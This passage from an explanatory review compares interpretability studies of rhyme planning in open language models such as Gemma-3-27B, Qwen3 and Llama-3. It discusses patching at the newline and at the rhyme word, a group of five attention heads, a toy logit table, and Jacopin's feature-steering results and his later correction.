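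In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, patching the rhyme word worked at layers throughout the network. These models apparently kept attending to that word while generating the second line. The information at the newline could be a backup or a by-product of attending to the rhyme word. Patching the newline alone can't rule out a backup, because the original rhyme word is still available.

Even Gemma-3-27B can get the rhyme from the rhyme word as well as from the newline. When *What's the plan?* blocked attention to either one, the model could still rhyme well, but it failed when the paper blocked both.

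These patching experiments also test only forward planning. The prompts supplied the opening words of the second line, and the score counted only the final rhyme. The results therefore show where the model gets the rhyme, but they don't show whether it builds the line around that rhyme.

### Five heads that score nothing alone

*Where's the Plan?* then looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Patching individual heads in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. The researchers instead ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the rhyme word and patched the top heads together.

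The top three heads had attention weights of at least 0.95, but patching all three did almost nothing. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed 46 percent of the rhymes, which is 73 percent of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. With path patching, which let only the changed rhyme word affect these heads, the figure rose to 57 percent of rhymes, or 90 percent of the full effect. Patching random heads, heads that attended to the comma, or MLPs had no effect.

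The 90 percent figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because five was the number of heads that performed best on the same five prompt pairs used for the test. The interval around the recovered share also extends past 100 percent. Adding more heads reduced the share of rhymes that changed to 47 percent at ten heads and 32 percent at fifteen.

A search that kept only heads with high individual scores would have missed all five, possibly because the heads are redundant. If one head carries the new rhyme while the other four carry the old one, the model may still produce the old rhyme, and self-repair could further reduce the measured effect of patching one head. Gradients taken in the original run could miss the heads for the same reason, since a small change to one of them might make no difference.

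The metric could explain this more simply. Suppose the old and new rhymes are the only two options, the new one starts 8 logits behind, and each head independently adds 1.6 logits to it.

| Heads patched | Logit difference | Chance of the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 | −6.4 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −4.8 | 0.8% |
| 3 | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| 4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |

This resembles the real result, although the heads in the example don't interact. Patching one head would most likely produce no new rhymes in 100 completions, but its contribution would be visible in the logit difference. Attribution patching on that metric would find it too.

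To distinguish these explanations, researchers could fix a second line that fits either rhyme and measure the logit difference between the two final words. If single heads now have clear effects, the sampled rhyme rate had missed them. If they still have none, researchers need to patch groups of heads or test both noising and denoising.

In Gemma 2 9B, logits can make this kind of analysis easier. *What's the plan?* examined words in the middle of the second line where steering changed the model's preferred continuation. In four couplets, patching two heads together recovered 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the logit difference. These heads read from both the rhyme word and the newline.

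### When feature steering succeeds and other methods fail

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reports a larger disagreement between methods. Six attempts to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including a contrastive steering vector and patching the whole residual stream, failed to make the intended word the model's top prediction. Jacopin then suppressed transcoder features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for another word. After "And found a hidden passage", this raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when the feature was added at the final token.

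Jacopin concludes that, of the methods tested, only feature steering can reveal the planning circuit. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because four of the six failed methods also injected transcoder features. The successful experiment differed by suppressing the natural rhyme and by measuring probability instead of the top prediction, and Jacopin names both differences as reasons for the earlier failures. Residual-stream patching had lowered the natural word's logit by 9.72, a very large effect, but this counted as zero because the intended word wasn't the top prediction.

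The successful result is also weak evidence of planning, because the prompt's final token comes immediately before the rhyme word. Jacopin chose features that write in directions similar to the target word's embedding, so adding one at that token should directly raise the word's probability. The effect was largest at the final token in 70 percent of the 136 combinations of prompt and alternative rhyme, but in 98 of the 136 the new word's probability stayed below one in a million.

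Jacopin reported in a July 2026 correction that intervening at the newline has no causal effect in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B, which fits the other studies of small models. The original claim to have reproduced the result from Claude therefore holds only in the sense that the intervention worked best at one position.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains part of the pattern. In Gemma-3, the newline begins to matter somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models get better at choosing articles as they grow. But architecture or training must matter too, because Gemma 2 9B can be steered at the newline, while patching there has no effect in a Llama-3 model almost eight times as large.

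One difference between the families is that Gemma-3 represents a comma followed by a line break as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one. A separate newline token might be a convenient place to store the rhyme, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models use the same tokens and don't rely on the newline.

Patching and steering agree on where Gemma 3 27B holds a planned rhyme, so the choice of tool seems less important there. It may matter more for specific words. Lindsey and colleagues could inject "rabbit" or "green" into Claude, but when *What's the plan?* tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models may plan a sound more than a word, or a single vector may be too crude to select a specific word.

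Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as planning. *What's the plan?* calls planning a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters, partly because steering at the rhyme word (the last word of the first line) works in every model. *Where's the Plan?* found the same dependence on the rhyme word, but treats it as ordinary conditioning on the prompt unless the newline also has a causal role. The second reading is a safer standard for claiming forward planning, because any model that rhymes has to use the rhyme word somehow. An effect at the newline is more informative because the newline doesn't specify a sound.

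But a model could plan its second line without using the newline, by repeatedly reading the rhyme word, so finding no effect at the newline isn't evidence against backward planning. Whether a model plans backward depends on whether the intermediate words change in ways that make the intended ending more likely.

Training may also affect how much a model plans. In ordinary pretraining, a model always receives the correct preceding text, so choosing the wrong article doesn't force it to choose the wrong noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which models continue from their own outputs, could encourage more planning. None of these studies isolates that effect. Their results also come from much weaker models than today's best, so they are a poor guide to how far ahead current systems plan.
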